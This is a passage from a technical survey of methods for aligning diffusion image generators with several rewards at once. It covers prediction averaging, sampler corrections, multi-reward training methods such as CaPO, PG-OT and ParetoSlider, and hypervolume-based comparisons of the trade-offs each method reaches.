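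*DeRaDiff* also derives a version for several rewards, but its experiments vary only the penalty. The derivation starts with an exponent for the base model equal to one minus the sum of the preference weights, then drops that factor from the final formulas. This makes no difference when the weights sum to one. Otherwise, the variance should be

```
v  =  1 / [ (1 − w1 − w2)/v0  +  w1/v1  +  w2/v2 ]
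```

and the mean needs a matching term for the base model. A developer who wants to set the trade-off and the penalty together should put these terms back.

### An objective defined step by step

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, set out to remove the approximation altogether. They change what the specialists are supposed to optimise. For each possible next image z, let Q(z) be the average reward of the finished picture if the base model completes it from there. At every step, the specialist should maximise the average of Q minus alpha times the KL divergence from the base model's step. The best step is then

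```
p(z | x_t)  =  p_base(z | x_t) · exp( Q(z) / alpha ) / Z
```

Q is an ordinary average, so the Q of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their Qs. The best step distribution for the combined reward is therefore exactly the product of the specialists' step distributions, each raised to the power of its preference weight. If these distributions are Gaussian, the product's mean and variance have the same formulas as in *DeRaDiff*, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two samplers are identical.

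The result is exact only for the new step-level objective, and it replaces one error with another relative to the original target. Q puts the average inside the exponential, the same swap that Diffusion Blend makes as an approximation. In the one-dimensional example, an ideal sampler for the step-level objective with very small steps ends with a mean of −2.31, whereas the tilted target has a mean of −1.91, so the sampler follows the rewards too strongly for the stated alpha.

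The experiments don't test the guarantee either, because Zhang and colleagues trained their specialists with Fan and colleagues' method, which uses the finished image's reward. On 25 test prompts with 32 images each, the base model scored 0.22 on ImageReward and −0.15 on rescaled VILA. With equal weights, the new sampler reached 0.61 and 0.26, and weight averaging reached 0.38 and 0.04. These results are good evidence for averaging steps instead of parameters, but they provide little evidence about the step-level theory.

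Zhang and colleagues left DB-MPA out of the comparison because it requires equal variances, and their specialists used different noise settings, 0.8 for ImageReward and 1.0 for VILA. In the standard sampler, this setting multiplies the noise's standard deviation, so the ImageReward specialist's variance is 0.64 times the VILA specialist's. This difference shifts the trade-off toward ImageReward. With equal preference weights, the formula for the mean gives ImageReward about 61% of the weight and VILA about 39%. Using one noise setting for all specialists avoids this shift and makes the sampler the same as DB-MPA.

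### Correcting the sampler

The problem in the one-dimensional example is general, and researchers described it before anyone applied prediction averaging to rewards. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) studied products of diffusion models, such as the product of a model for "a horse" and one for "a sandy beach". Adding noise to the product of two distributions gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying. Summing the models' score functions gives the score of the second result, but an ordinary diffusion sampler needs the score of the first.

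The summed score functions do still describe a valid path. At each noise level they belong to some distribution, and at zero noise that distribution is exactly the product. The ordinary sampler fails because its images don't have the right distribution at each level. Du and colleagues let them settle with Langevin steps, a kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling:

```
x  ←  x  +  (h/2) · combined score function  +  √h · fresh noise
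```

where h is a small step size. After several such steps at one noise level, the sampler lowers the noise and repeats. In the one-dimensional example, the numbers would settle around −0.89 at noise variance 1 and then drift toward −1.91 as the noise disappears.

On two-dimensional test distributions, the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product rose from −6.47 with ordinary sampling to 1.79 with Langevin steps. Using the same computation for more ordinary denoising steps raised it only to −2.92. The gain on images was smaller. In one test, Du and colleagues combined five copies of a model, each controlling the position of one object. All the objects were in the right place in 57.4% of images with ordinary sampling, 60.2% with Langevin steps and 62.3% with a more advanced version.

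Better results, up to 72.7%, required a network that outputs an explicit log density, which lets the sampler reject bad moves. Such a network needs twice the memory and computation, and specialists tuned from an ordinary model don't output this density. Even without such a network, the extra steps can make sampling up to five times slower.

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, correct the distribution with particles instead. Each particle follows the ordinary averaged prediction and carries a weight that records how far the averaging has gone wrong. For two specialists with score functions s1 and s2, the logarithm of the weight changes at each step by

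```
−  w1 · w2 · (v/2) · ‖ s1 − s2 ‖²
```

where v is the variance of the noise added in that step. Images on which the specialists disagree lose weight, which counteracts the tendency to overrate undecided images. In the one-dimensional example at noise variance 1, the two score functions differ by 3.4 at x = 0 but by only 2.9 at x = −2, so the correction moves the particles toward the true mean. It needs no reward queries and no network runs beyond those for the particles themselves.

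The practical problem is again that too few particles survive. Skreta and colleagues applied the idea to SDXL's usual way of strengthening the prompt's influence, which combines predictions made with and without the prompt. Even large batches collapsed into nearly identical images. Shrinking the particle weights and resampling during only part of the process helped, but a batch of 1,024 still contained only about 16 distinct images. Average ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.13, but the test used only eight prompts, and the corrected sampler also used a different prompt strength.

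Their drug-design test comes closer to combining rewards. It uses two models, each generating molecules to bind a different protein. In the setting that averages their predictions equally, the correction barely changed the average product of the two binding scores, from 64.3 to 64.1, but raised the share of molecules that beat known ones on both proteins from 25% to 28%. The benefit was clearer when the sampler aimed at a much sharper product of the two distributions, where the correction raised the average product of the scores from 68.1 to 75.5.

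Neither Du and colleagues nor Skreta and colleagues tested specialists tuned on image rewards. Before spending compute on a correction, a developer can check how strongly the specialists disagree by comparing their predictions on the same noisy images. If the predictions differ little, averaging them introduces little error to correct.

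## Training one model on several rewards

A developer can train a single model on all the rewards together instead of combining specialist models afterwards. Most such methods fix the trade-off between rewards during training, so users with different preferences get the same model. ParetoSlider, from April 2026, trains the model to take the preference weights as an input, so each user can choose the trade-off.

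### A weighted sum fixed in advance

The simplest approach is to train on a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights fixed. Many developers use Flow-GRPO for this. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and each image's advantage is its score standardised within the group. Each update makes the denoising steps that produced images with positive advantages more likely and the steps that produced the others less likely. The method also caps the size of each update and adds a KL penalty. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes an image model trained in this framework on an aesthetic reward and a text-alignment reward.

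The choice of weights may have little effect. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* includes training runs with fixed weights on four rewards: CLIP and ICT, which measure prompt alignment, and HPS and HP, which model human preference. These runs used reward gradients instead of Flow-GRPO. The table shows how often the tuned model's image beat the base model's on each reward.

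| Weights for ICT : HP : CLIP : HPS | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 51% | 52% | 47% | 83% |
| 2 : 3 : 2 : 3 | 51% | 56% | 47% | 86% |
| 4 : 4 : 1 : 1 | 52% | 57% | 44% | 80% |

Cutting the weight on HPS from a quarter to a tenth hardly changed its lead. HP reached 90% when it was the only reward, but stayed below 60% in the mixture even with four tenths of the weight. A developer who wants a particular balance may therefore have to train repeatedly to find the right weights.

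### Learning only from undominated images

Several methods try to avoid this search by considering the rewards separately before adding them up. They drop any image that another image for the same prompt dominates, and train on the rest. *POCA*, which trains models to render text inside images, does this because weighted sums are often unstable and hard to balance for that task.

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of the idea to image generators. It trains the generator together with a second network that expands the user's prompt. In each round, the generator makes a batch of images, and the update uses only those that no other image in the batch dominates. In the paper's experiments and a user study, Parrot beat several baselines on aesthetics, human preference, prompt alignment and the positive feeling an image evokes.

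Parrot also gives users a little control. During training, the program puts a marker for one reward in front of the expanded prompt and weights the update by that reward. At generation time, all the markers are included by default, but a user can include only some of them. The hallway buyer could ask for beauty this way but couldn't set how much beauty to trade for fidelity.

*Flow-Multi* (Lee and Choi, 2026) adds the same filter to Flow-GRPO. It generates four images per prompt and scores them on aesthetics, PickScore, CLIPScore and whether the requested objects, colours, counts and positions are right. An image gets an advantage of zero if another image in the group dominates it. The method still combines the remaining images' rewards into a single score, using a weighted sum with equal weights.

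With four rewards and only four images, the filter removes few images. If the rewards were independent, an average of 3.4 of the four images would survive, compared with 2.1 with two rewards. Correlated rewards would make the filter stricter. The model learns nothing from dominated images because their advantage is zero, while a survivor with a below-average sum counts as a bad example. Because the program compares survivors with the average over all prompts, even the best image for a difficult prompt can count as a bad example.

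Flow-Multi raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark of object placement and attributes, from 0.70 to 0.87. Most of the gain came from object positions, where accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and from matching attributes to objects. The test prompts were new to the model, but the benchmark uses the same object detector as the fourth training reward. The improvement seems concentrated in that reward rather than balanced across all four, since the other three hardly changed. The aesthetic score rose from 5.80 to 5.86, CLIPScore stayed at 0.28, and PickScore fell from 22.32 to 22.23.

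It is also unclear how much the filter contributed, because Lee and Choi (2025) don't include a run with the same four rewards and no filter. They compare their model with a Flow-GRPO model that they trained themselves, which scored 0.72. The manuscript they submitted to the journal says that Flow-GRPO's developers originally reported a score of 0.92.

### CaPO: pairs from the top and the bottom

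CaPO, for which Lee and colleagues developed their win rates, trains on pairs of images made in advance. The base model generates 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts, and three reward models score them for general preference, prompt alignment and aesthetics. CaPO converts the scores to win rates. For each prompt, it then selects an upper set of images that no other image dominates and a lower set of images that dominate no other. It removes images in both sets and pairs a random image from the upper set with a random one from the lower.

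In the tilted target, an image's reward equals alpha times log(p_target/p_base) plus a constant, so a tuned model implies a reward for every image. Computing the probabilities is too hard, so CaPO estimates the implied reward from how much better the tuned model predicts the noise added to that image than the base model does. For each pair, the loss is

```
[ ( R(upper) − R(lower) )  −  ( implied reward(upper) − implied reward(lower) ) ]²
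```

where R is the plain average of the three win rates. Older methods of this family only record which image won. CaPO also uses the size of the difference, so a narrow win doesn't push the model as far as a clear one.

Equal weights come back in through that average, and they can overrule the selection. Suppose a prompt has four images and two rewards.

| Image | Fidelity win rate | Beauty win rate | Average | Set |
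|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.45 | upper |
| B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 | lower |
| C | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | upper |
| D | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.55 | lower |

If the program pairs A with D, the target difference is −0.10, so the model learns to favour D, which was meant to be the bad example. The selection rule allows such pairs, but they should be a minority.

On average, the selection helped. Lee and colleagues compared it with two alternatives: choosing the pair with the highest and lowest sum of win rates, and averaging the weights of three specialists. The numbers are the tuned model's win rates against the base model, according to each reward.

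| Base model and method | Preference | Alignment | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, summed rewards | 61.2% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| SDXL, averaged specialists | 59.4% | 52.8% | 77.6% |
| SDXL, upper and lower sets | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| SD3 Medium, summed rewards | 57.8% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| SD3 Medium, averaged specialists | 59.4% | 54.9% | 67.6% |
| SD3 Medium, upper and lower sets | 59.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% |

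CaPO's advantage over summed rewards is large for aesthetics on SD3 Medium and small elsewhere. Weight averaging scores nearly as well as CaPO, and better on one of the six measures. These scores come from the same reward models that were used in training. On GenEval, which was not used in training, CaPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3 Medium's from 0.68 to 0.71.

### A separate target for every prompt

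The best score an image can reach depends on the prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* attributes much over-optimisation to training that ignores this and pushes every prompt toward the same target. The usual loss is a constant minus the weighted sum of the rewards. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the real problem seems to be that the loss keeps pushing the rewards higher without limit. Once an image is about as good as its prompt allows, training can raise its score further only by exploiting flaws in the reward models.

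The proposed method, PG-OT, sets a limit for each prompt. Before training, the base model generates 50 images per prompt, and PG-OT keeps the reward scores of the undominated ones as that prompt's frontier. During training, it matches the scores of new, dominated images to points on the frontier and penalises the squared distance between them. It treats the matching as an optimal transport problem, spreading the images over the frontier points so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. The penalty weakens as an image's scores approach the points they are matched to.

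A second stage uses the new images as targets, so the frontier can grow. Each image has its own transport problem, whose targets are all the images that dominate it. Because each problem has a single starting point, there is only one way to distribute it over the targets. If the targets have equal weight, the loss therefore pulls the image toward their average. Neither stage uses a user's preferences.

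Between the two stages, the method drops unreliable rewards. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can inspect images, to check for early signs of over-optimisation. If there are any, the method removes the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model being trained. In the experiments, it kept ICT and HP, which predict human choices correctly about 88% of the time, and rejected HPS and CLIP, which do so 73% and 60% of the time.

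With PG-OT, 48% of images scored higher than the base model's on both ICT and HP, compared with 30% for the best fixed weighted sum, 27% for the best weight average and 36% for training on HP alone. On all four rewards, the figure was 17% for PG-OT and 14% for HP alone. PG-OT's images scored lower than the base model's on CLIP more often than they scored higher, although the average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.353.

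Ten annotators also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the base model in 76% of comparisons and to a fixed weighted sum in 80%, but to the model trained only on HP in 61%. Training on a single good reward therefore came closer to PG-OT than any of the mixtures did. Since the weighted sums kept all four rewards throughout, part of PG-OT's lead probably comes from dropping the weak ones. The experiments don't include the natural comparison, a weighted sum of only ICT and HP.

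All these selection methods remove bad compromises without deciding among the good ones. A plain but exact poster and a beautiful but incomplete one both pass the filter, so choosing between them takes another rule. Flow-Multi and CaPO use equal weights, and PG-OT uses distances between scores, but the manager and the hallway buyer would each have chosen differently.

### ParetoSlider: the weights as an input

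In ParetoSlider, which Golan and colleagues developed, each round of training works as follows.

1. For each prompt, draw a set of preference weights. Most draws are uniform over all the possible weights. A fixed share of them put everything on one reward or, when there are more than two rewards, on a pair, because uniform draws would never land exactly on these extremes.
2. Generate a group of images from the prompt and the weights.
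3. Score every image on every reward, and standardise each reward separately within the group. This gives each image one advantage per reward.
4. Compute a separate loss for each reward.
5. Multiply the losses by the preference weights, add them up, add a KL penalty and update the model.

During training, the model receives the weights as input representing the user's preferences, and the same weights then set how much each reward counts in scoring the generated image. After training, a user chooses the weights and the model generates an image in the usual way, without running specialist models or querying the rewards.

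The losses come from DiffusionNFT, a training method for flow-matching models. It takes a finished image, mixes it with fresh noise and asks the network for the velocity at that point. The true velocity v is the noise minus the image. Write v_new for the prediction of the network in training and v_old for that of an older copy. The method builds two further predictions, one a small step from the old toward the new and the other an equal step in the opposite direction:

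```
v_plus   =  (1 − b) · v_old  +  b · v_new
v_minus  =  (1 + b) · v_old  −  b · v_new
```

with b = 0.1 in the experiments. The loss for reward m is

```
loss_m  =  rho_m · ‖ v_plus − v ‖²  +  (1 − rho_m) · ‖ v_minus − v ‖²
```

The steering coefficient rho_m depends on the image's advantage A_m:

```
rho_m  =  1/2  +  1/2 · clip( A_m / c, −1, 1 )
```

where clip cuts off values outside the range from −1 to 1. For a single noisy image, setting the derivative to zero shows where the loss sends the network:

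```
v_new  =  v_old  +  ( (2 · rho_m − 1) / b ) · ( v − v_old )
```

An average image has a coefficient of 1/2 and leaves the prediction unchanged. An above-average image moves the prediction toward the velocity that leads to that image, and a below-average one moves it away. The method requires only the reward's score, so it works equally well with rewards that have no usable gradient.

In the main image experiment, Golan and colleagues first gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium six epochs of ordinary training on PickScore and CLIPScore, then trained it to move between photorealism and pencil sketches. On held-out metrics, the single model matched or beat models trained separately for fixed weights. The method also worked for video and for image editing, where the user trades the strength of an edit against preservation of the original. These conflicts are easy to see. Prompt fidelity and beauty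 overlap much more, and the paper has no experiment on that pair.

### Does it matter when the rewards are mixed?

Golan and colleagues argue that the program should mix the losses rather than the advantages. In their example, two rewards have equal weights, and an image has advantages of 2 and 0. With c set to 1, the first advantage exceeds the limit, so its coefficient is 1, and the second gets 1/2. The two squared terms are the same for both rewards, so mixing the losses is equivalent to averaging the coefficients, which gives 3/4. Mixing the advantages first gives an average of 1, and so a coefficient of 1. By the formula above, the prediction then moves twice as far as it does with mixed losses, as if the image were excellent on both rewards.

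The difference arises only because the first advantage hits the limit. In the training runs, c was 5 and each prompt had 24 images. None of 24 standardised scores can exceed 4.8, so no image reached the limit. With c at 5, the coefficients in the example are 0.7 and 0.5. Their average is 0.6, which is also the coefficient for the mixed advantage of 1. At these settings, mixing the losses is the same as adding separately standardised advantages, which is essentially what Liu and colleagues do for language models.

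The order still made a large difference in the ablation test, in which Golan and colleagues trained three versions from the same starting point for 12 epochs each. With late mixing, equal weights produced a blend of photograph and sketch. With early mixing, the model collapsed toward photorealism at equal weights and jumped from one style to the other as the weights changed.

Standardisation must explain this, since the limit can't. Early mixing standardises only the total of the raw rewards, which favours the reward with the larger spread. It also amplifies the differences that remain when two rewards partly cancel. If photorealism and sketchiness have a correlation of −0.8, the even mix of their standardised scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Early mixing rescales this to 1, so small differences in the total produce updates about three times as large as they would under late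 mixing.

The third version combined the losses with the smooth Tchebycheff rule and also collapsed toward photorealism. Golan and colleagues suspect that the rule switches too abruptly between rewards. Another problem may be that they applied it to losses, though it is meant to compare shortfalls in reward. When the new and old networks agree, v_plus and v_minus are identical, so every reward has the same loss regardless of how the image scored. Because the rule follows the largest weighted loss, it then favors whichever reward has the larger weight. At 60:40 it would train on the first reward alone, which would explain the jumps.

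This explanation holds only if the losses are large compared with the smoothing strength, which was 5. If the program averages the squared errors over the image instead of summing them, the losses are probably well below 5 and the rule nearly reduces to half the weighted sum, which would make the collapse hard to explain. Either way, the test provides little evidence about a Tchebycheff rule applied to the rewards themselves.

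### How the weights enter the network

Training changes only a LoRA adapter and some small added networks, which have about 7 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model. The weights reach the image by two routes. A small network converts them into a vector and adds it to the timestep embedding, the signal that tells every layer how noisy the current image is. Another network produces a second vector, d, which every transformer block adds to its internal representation of the image:

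```
h  ←  h  +  g · d
```

Here h is the block's representation and g is a gate that the block already uses to scale its output. All blocks share the same d. Its initial values are close to zero, so the weights have almost no effect at first, and the model keeps its existing abilities while it learns to use the weights.

Golan and colleagues tried three alternatives. Giving every block its own vector also produced smooth transitions, but it needs a larger network and gave slightly weaker control. Turning the weights into four extra tokens in front of the prompt worked less well, and the images drifted toward the dominant reward. A design that used the timestep signal and then adjusted only the last block's output had the same problems. It was also highly prone to over-optimisation, apparently because the model could satisfy a reward with superficial changes at the end without learning to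 denoise differently.

The best place to feed in the weights can depend on the base model. For the editing model FLUX Kontext, the developers fed them into the stream that processes text, because that stream carries most of the model's instructions.

### What the theory guarantees

A model that minimises the weighted sum of the losses, with all weights positive, is Pareto-optimal in the losses. Users care about rewards, and showing that the model is also Pareto-optimal in the rewards takes further assumptions. Golan and colleagues state these assumptions in a theorem about models within a fixed KL divergence of the base model.

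- Each loss is a strictly decreasing function of the average reward, so a lower loss always means a higher reward.
- A small change in the loss never corresponds to a huge change in the reward. The reward changes by at most K times as much.
- For the user's weights, the trained model's weighted loss is within e of the lowest possible.

Now take any other allowed model that is at least as good on every reward. The theorem says that it can be better on reward m by at most

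```
K · e / w_m
```

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.025 for the manager's fidelity weight of 0.8 and 0.1 for the beauty weight of 0.2. The guarantee gets weaker as a reward's weight falls, and there is no guarantee when the weight is zero.

Golan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that DiffusionNFT meets the proof's assumptions. The first assumption looks doubtful because the method standardises each reward within its group. If every image for a prompt scored one point higher, the average reward would rise, but the advantages and steering coefficients used in the loss would stay the same. The loss can give a direction for improving the model, but it is a poor measure of the model's current quality.

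Even if the assumptions held, the theorem would not guarantee that the slider reaches every good compromise, because mixing the losses linearly can miss points where the Pareto front curves inward, just as a weighted sum of rewards can. The support for ParetoSlider therefore comes from its experiments. Its results also depend on the rewards, and Golan and colleagues warn that a sketch reward that responds to any greyscale picture would distort the whole range of trade-offs.

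### Other ways to tell a model what the user wants

Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 method for language models, writes the desired reward values into the prompt. The network needs no new parts, but it must learn what the numbers mean. An image generator would pass them through a text encoder built for descriptions, which may handle "beauty 0.8" poorly. The closest test on an image model is the version of ParetoSlider that puts extra tokens in front of the prompt. Those tokens were learned vectors rather than written numbers, and they still gave weaker control than changing the blocks directly.

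PPD, presented in 2025, replaces the reward weights with a description of the user. As Golan and colleagues describe it, a model that processes both images and text summarises a few pairs of pictures the user has ranked as an embedding, a list of numbers. The image generator learns from existing comparisons to produce images that suit the user each embedding describes. This could capture a liking for abstract posters that no available reward measures. But the method can only blend the tastes of users in its training data, and users can't directly adjust it to get slightly more fidelity. Explicit weights would suit the club manager better, since the manager knows exactly what the poster must contain.

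## Measuring which trade-offs each method reaches

Several research groups have compared these methods, and their rankings differ. Models retrained for each set of reward weights ranked first in one comparison and last in another. Part of the disagreement could come from how the researchers measured the results, so this section describes the measurements first.

### Drawing the front and measuring its area

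To see which trade-offs a method reaches, a developer sweeps the preference weights, for example from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each setting, the method generates images for the same list of prompts, and the developer averages each reward over those images. Each setting gives one point on a plot with a reward on each axis. When one reward has all the weight, weight averaging and prediction averaging both reduce to the same specialist, so they can differ only at the settings in between.

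Hypervolume turns the plot into one number. Take the three undominated models from the first section's table of invented examples, with fidelity and beauty scores of (0.90, 0.30) for A, (0.75, 0.60) for B and (0.40, 0.85) for D. With the reference point at (0, 0), each model dominates a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area they cover together:

```
A covers          0.90 · 0.30             =  0.270
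B adds            0.75 · (0.60 − 0.30)    =  0.225
D adds            0.40 · (0.85 − 0.60)    =  0.100
hypervolume                               =  0.595
```

The dominated models C and E would add no area. Moving the reference point to (0.3, 0.2) shrinks the total area to 0.22. The area that only B covers stays at 0.105, while the areas covered only by the extreme models shrink, from 0.10 to 0.025 for D and from 0.045 to 0.015 for A. A reference point close to the scores therefore favours methods that do well in the middle of the trade-off range.

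Hypervolumes are comparable only when they are computed with the same rewards, scaling and reference point. *Sample Reward Soups* reports hypervolumes from about 325 to 500 for aesthetics paired with file size, and from about 0.08 to 0.18 for aesthetics paired with a preference score.

### Checking that the slider works

Hypervolume depends only on the rewards a method reaches, not on which settings produced them. A method can therefore have a large hypervolume even if moving its slider toward beauty sometimes makes the images less beautiful. Golan and colleagues check for this by computing the rank correlation between the requested weight and the measured reward, averaged over the two rewards.

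Suppose beauty scores 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.80 and 0.85 at five evenly spaced weights. The rank correlation between weight and score is high, at 0.90, but a single step covers 89% of the range, so a user who wants something in the middle can't get it. Golan and colleagues therefore also report the largest visible jump between neighbouring settings. They measure it with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them.

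Both measures can be misleading. With only three settings, a perfect correlation would arise by chance one time in six. The largest jump depends on how many weight settings the developer tests. For ParetoSlider, it was 0.53 with five settings and 0.18 with 21. It would also be zero for a method that ignored the weights.

A high score on a reward may reflect over-optimisation if the method trains on that reward or uses it to pick candidates, so a fair comparison also needs held-out metrics. A metric can be only partly held out, since two preference models trained on similar human choices can share blind spots.

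### Fidelity against aesthetics on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Cheng and colleagues combined ImageReward and VILA on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tested every method on 1,000 new prompts, which GPT-4 wrote in the style of the 25 training prompts. They also retrained the model for each set of reward weights, as a benchmark for the best achievable result. CoDe chose among 20 candidates every five steps. Each cell gives the average ImageReward score followed by the rescaled VILA score. The untuned model scored −0.22 and −0.14.

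| Method | ImageReward weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained for each weight | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.43 / −0.11 |
| Prediction averaging | 0.05 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.36 / −0.01 |
| One random specialist per step | 0.07 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.37 / −0.04 |
| CoDe | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.30 / −0.04 | 0.41 / −0.10 |
| Reward guidance | −0.25 / 0.32 | −0.08 / 0.14 | 0.21 / −0.04 |
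| Weight averaging | −0.20 / 0.23 | −0.12 / −0.04 | 0.21 / −0.14 |

Weight averaging fails the straight-line test at all three settings on both rewards. The ImageReward specialist scores 0.41 on ImageReward and −0.17 on VILA, and the VILA specialist scores −0.19 and 0.47. Picking one of them by coin toss for each image would average 0.11 and 0.15, well above the evenly averaged model's −0.12 and −0.04. Prediction averaging with the same specialists passes at every setting. Weight-averaged models did pass in Rame and colleagues' diffusion experiment.

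The gain in the weighted sum over the untuned model makes the methods easier to compare.

| Method | Gain at 0.2 | Gain at 0.5 | Gain at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained for each weight | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Prediction averaging | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| One random specialist per step | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| CoDe | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Reward guidance | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Weight averaging | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

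At equal weights, prediction averaging gains about 4.2 times as much as weight averaging, 1.4 times as much as CoDe and twice as much as reward guidance. The paper's text gives these factors as 3.92, 1.95 and 1.33, so it seems to swap CoDe and reward guidance.

At the club manager's weights of 0.8 and 0.2, CoDe is slightly ahead of prediction averaging, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that prediction averaging consistently beats the other methods. CoDe is much weaker for the hallway buyer because it barely improves VILA at any setting. Its VILA scores vary by only 0.16 across the sweep, compared with 0.64 for prediction averaging.

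Hypervolume measures this difference in coverage. The reference point is the untuned model's scores, and the calculation includes all five settings, two of which are the extremes. The retrained models reach 0.27, prediction averaging 0.23, reward guidance 0.09, CoDe 0.07 and weight averaging 0.03. CoDe has a lower hypervolume than reward guidance even though it has the larger gain at two of the three mixed settings.

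The retrained models' scores are not a strict upper bound. The model trained with a weight of 0.8 on ImageReward scores higher than the ImageReward specialist on both rewards, so the specialist can't have reached its optimum.

All these scores come from the rewards that trained the specialists and steered the samplers. Cheng and colleagues report no held-out metric for this comparison, so the scores can't show how much of each gain is over-optimisation, but they do show how well the gains carry over to new prompts. At equal weights, prediction averaging gained 0.50 on the 25 training prompts and 0.42 on the test prompts, while CoDe gained 0.24 and 0.31. At the manager's weights, prediction averaging led CoDe by 0.56 to 0.30 on the training prompts but fell slightly behind on the test prompts. Some of that change may come from differences between the prompt sets, but it is what one would expect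 if specialists perform worse on unfamiliar prompts and a training-free sampler doesn't.

### More prompts, a larger model and another laboratory

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 700 new test prompts and with 550 training prompts from GenEval, which also cover counting, positions and pairs of objects. At equal weights, prediction averaging scored 0.13 on ImageReward and 0.47 on VILA, while weight averaging scored −0.09 and 0.21. Choosing between the two specialists at random would average 0.035 and 0.42, so weight averaging again did worse than random choice on both rewards.

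The samplers did worse on these prompts. The untuned model scored −0.20 and −0.04, and CoDe reached only 0.05 and 0.01 at equal weights. CoDe raised the weighted sum by 0.15, slightly less than weight averaging (0.18) and far less than prediction averaging (0.42). Reward guidance raised VILA to 0.27 but cut ImageReward to −0.35, and at the manager's weights its images had a lower weighted sum than the untuned model's. The experiment did not include retrained models for comparison.

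A third test used SDXL, whose denoising network is more than five times as large, but only one prompt, "an orange colored sandwich", for both training and testing. At equal weights, prediction averaging scored 0.25 and 0.55 on the two rewards, while weight averaging scored −0.10 and 0.27. Changing the weights barely affected CoDe's ImageReward score, which stayed between −0.87 and −0.89. Cheng and colleagues suspect that SDXL's decoder is more sensitive to noise in the half-finished images that CoDe has to score.

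Zhang and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent check, using specialists they trained themselves. At equal weights, their step-averaging sampler raised the weighted sum of rewards by 0.40, while weight averaging raised it by 0.18. This gap is similar to the earlier one, but the experiment used the same rewards and training method, and only 25 test prompts.

### A sampler against averaged specialists

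*Sample Reward Soups* compares its sampler, which estimates reward gradients by trial and error, with weight averaging on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers trained specialists with AlignProp and with two reinforcement-learning methods, DDPO and TDPO. They paired the aesthetics reward with small file size on animal prompts, and with HPSv2 or PickScore on prompts from the Human Preference Dataset. The sampler reached the best Pareto front for all three pairs, and for aesthetics, HPSv2 and PickScore combined at 13 sets of reward weights.

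The specialists were trained on 45 animal prompts or 750 prompts from the preference dataset, then evaluated on prompts outside their training sets. This put them at a disadvantage to the sampler, which has no training prompts. The comparison therefore tests how well the specialists generalise as much as how well averaging works.

Training on the animal prompts eventually collapsed and produced meaningless images, so the researchers used earlier versions of the specialists. For AlignProp, they took the aesthetics specialist after 6 epochs and the file-size specialist after 2. For DDPO, they took the aesthetics specialist after 130 epochs and the file-size specialist after 80. The original recipe for weight averaging uses the same training settings for every specialist, and specialists with such different amounts of training may not average well.

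The front also measures the sampler by the same rewards that the sampler queries thousands of times per prompt. The paper's held-out metrics give a less one-sided result. This table covers the runs that combined aesthetics with HPSv2, which used neither CLIP similarity to the prompt nor PickScore in training or sampling. The untuned model scored 0.2574 on CLIP and 0.2190 on PickScore.

| Method | CLIP, aesthetic weight 0.2 | CLIP, 0.6 | CLIP, 1.0 | PickScore, 0.2 | PickScore, 0.6 | PickScore, 1.0 |
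|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 0.2566 | 0.2545 | 0.2324 | 0.2291 | 0.2236 | 0.2142 |
| AlignProp, averaged | 0.2646 | 0.2631 | 0.2171 | 0.2216 | 0.2214 | 0.2069 |
| TDPO, averaged | 0.2613 | 0.2583 | 0.1128 | 0.2221 | 0.2201 | 0.1827 |
| DDPO, averaged | 0.2568 | 0.2509 | 0.2237 | 0.2235 | 0.2229 | 0.2065 |

The sampler has the highest PickScore at all six weights tested, but the averaged AlignProp models have higher CLIP scores at every weight except 1.0, so their images match the prompt slightly better at those weights. When aesthetics is paired with file size, the averaged DDPO models beat the sampler on held-out HPSv2 at five of the six weights. The sampler's clearest advantage is at the aesthetic extreme, where the TDPO specialist's images bear little relation to the prompt.

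The researchers also compared the sampler with models fine-tuned on the weighted sum of aesthetics and file size, and the sampler's front was again better. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the retrained models beat CoDe clearly at two of the three mixed settings and narrowly at the third. The two studies used different samplers and different rewards, so they don't show whether sampling generally beats retraining.

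On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the sampler also reached better combinations of aesthetics and PickScore than averaging the weights of specialist models tuned with Flow-GRPO. Including the DAS results, two groups have found that their samplers outperform weight averaging, but each tested its own sampler mainly on the rewards that guided it.

### Photorealism against sketch on Stable Diffusion 3.5

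Golan and colleagues compared ParetoSlider with other methods on a trade-off between photographs and pencil sketches, using 100 test prompts. They trained a separate model for each of five fixed sets of weights, from the same starting point and for the same 12 epochs as ParetoSlider. For a baseline without training, they had Google's Gemini 3 rewrite each prompt to ask for a photograph, a sketch or an even blend.

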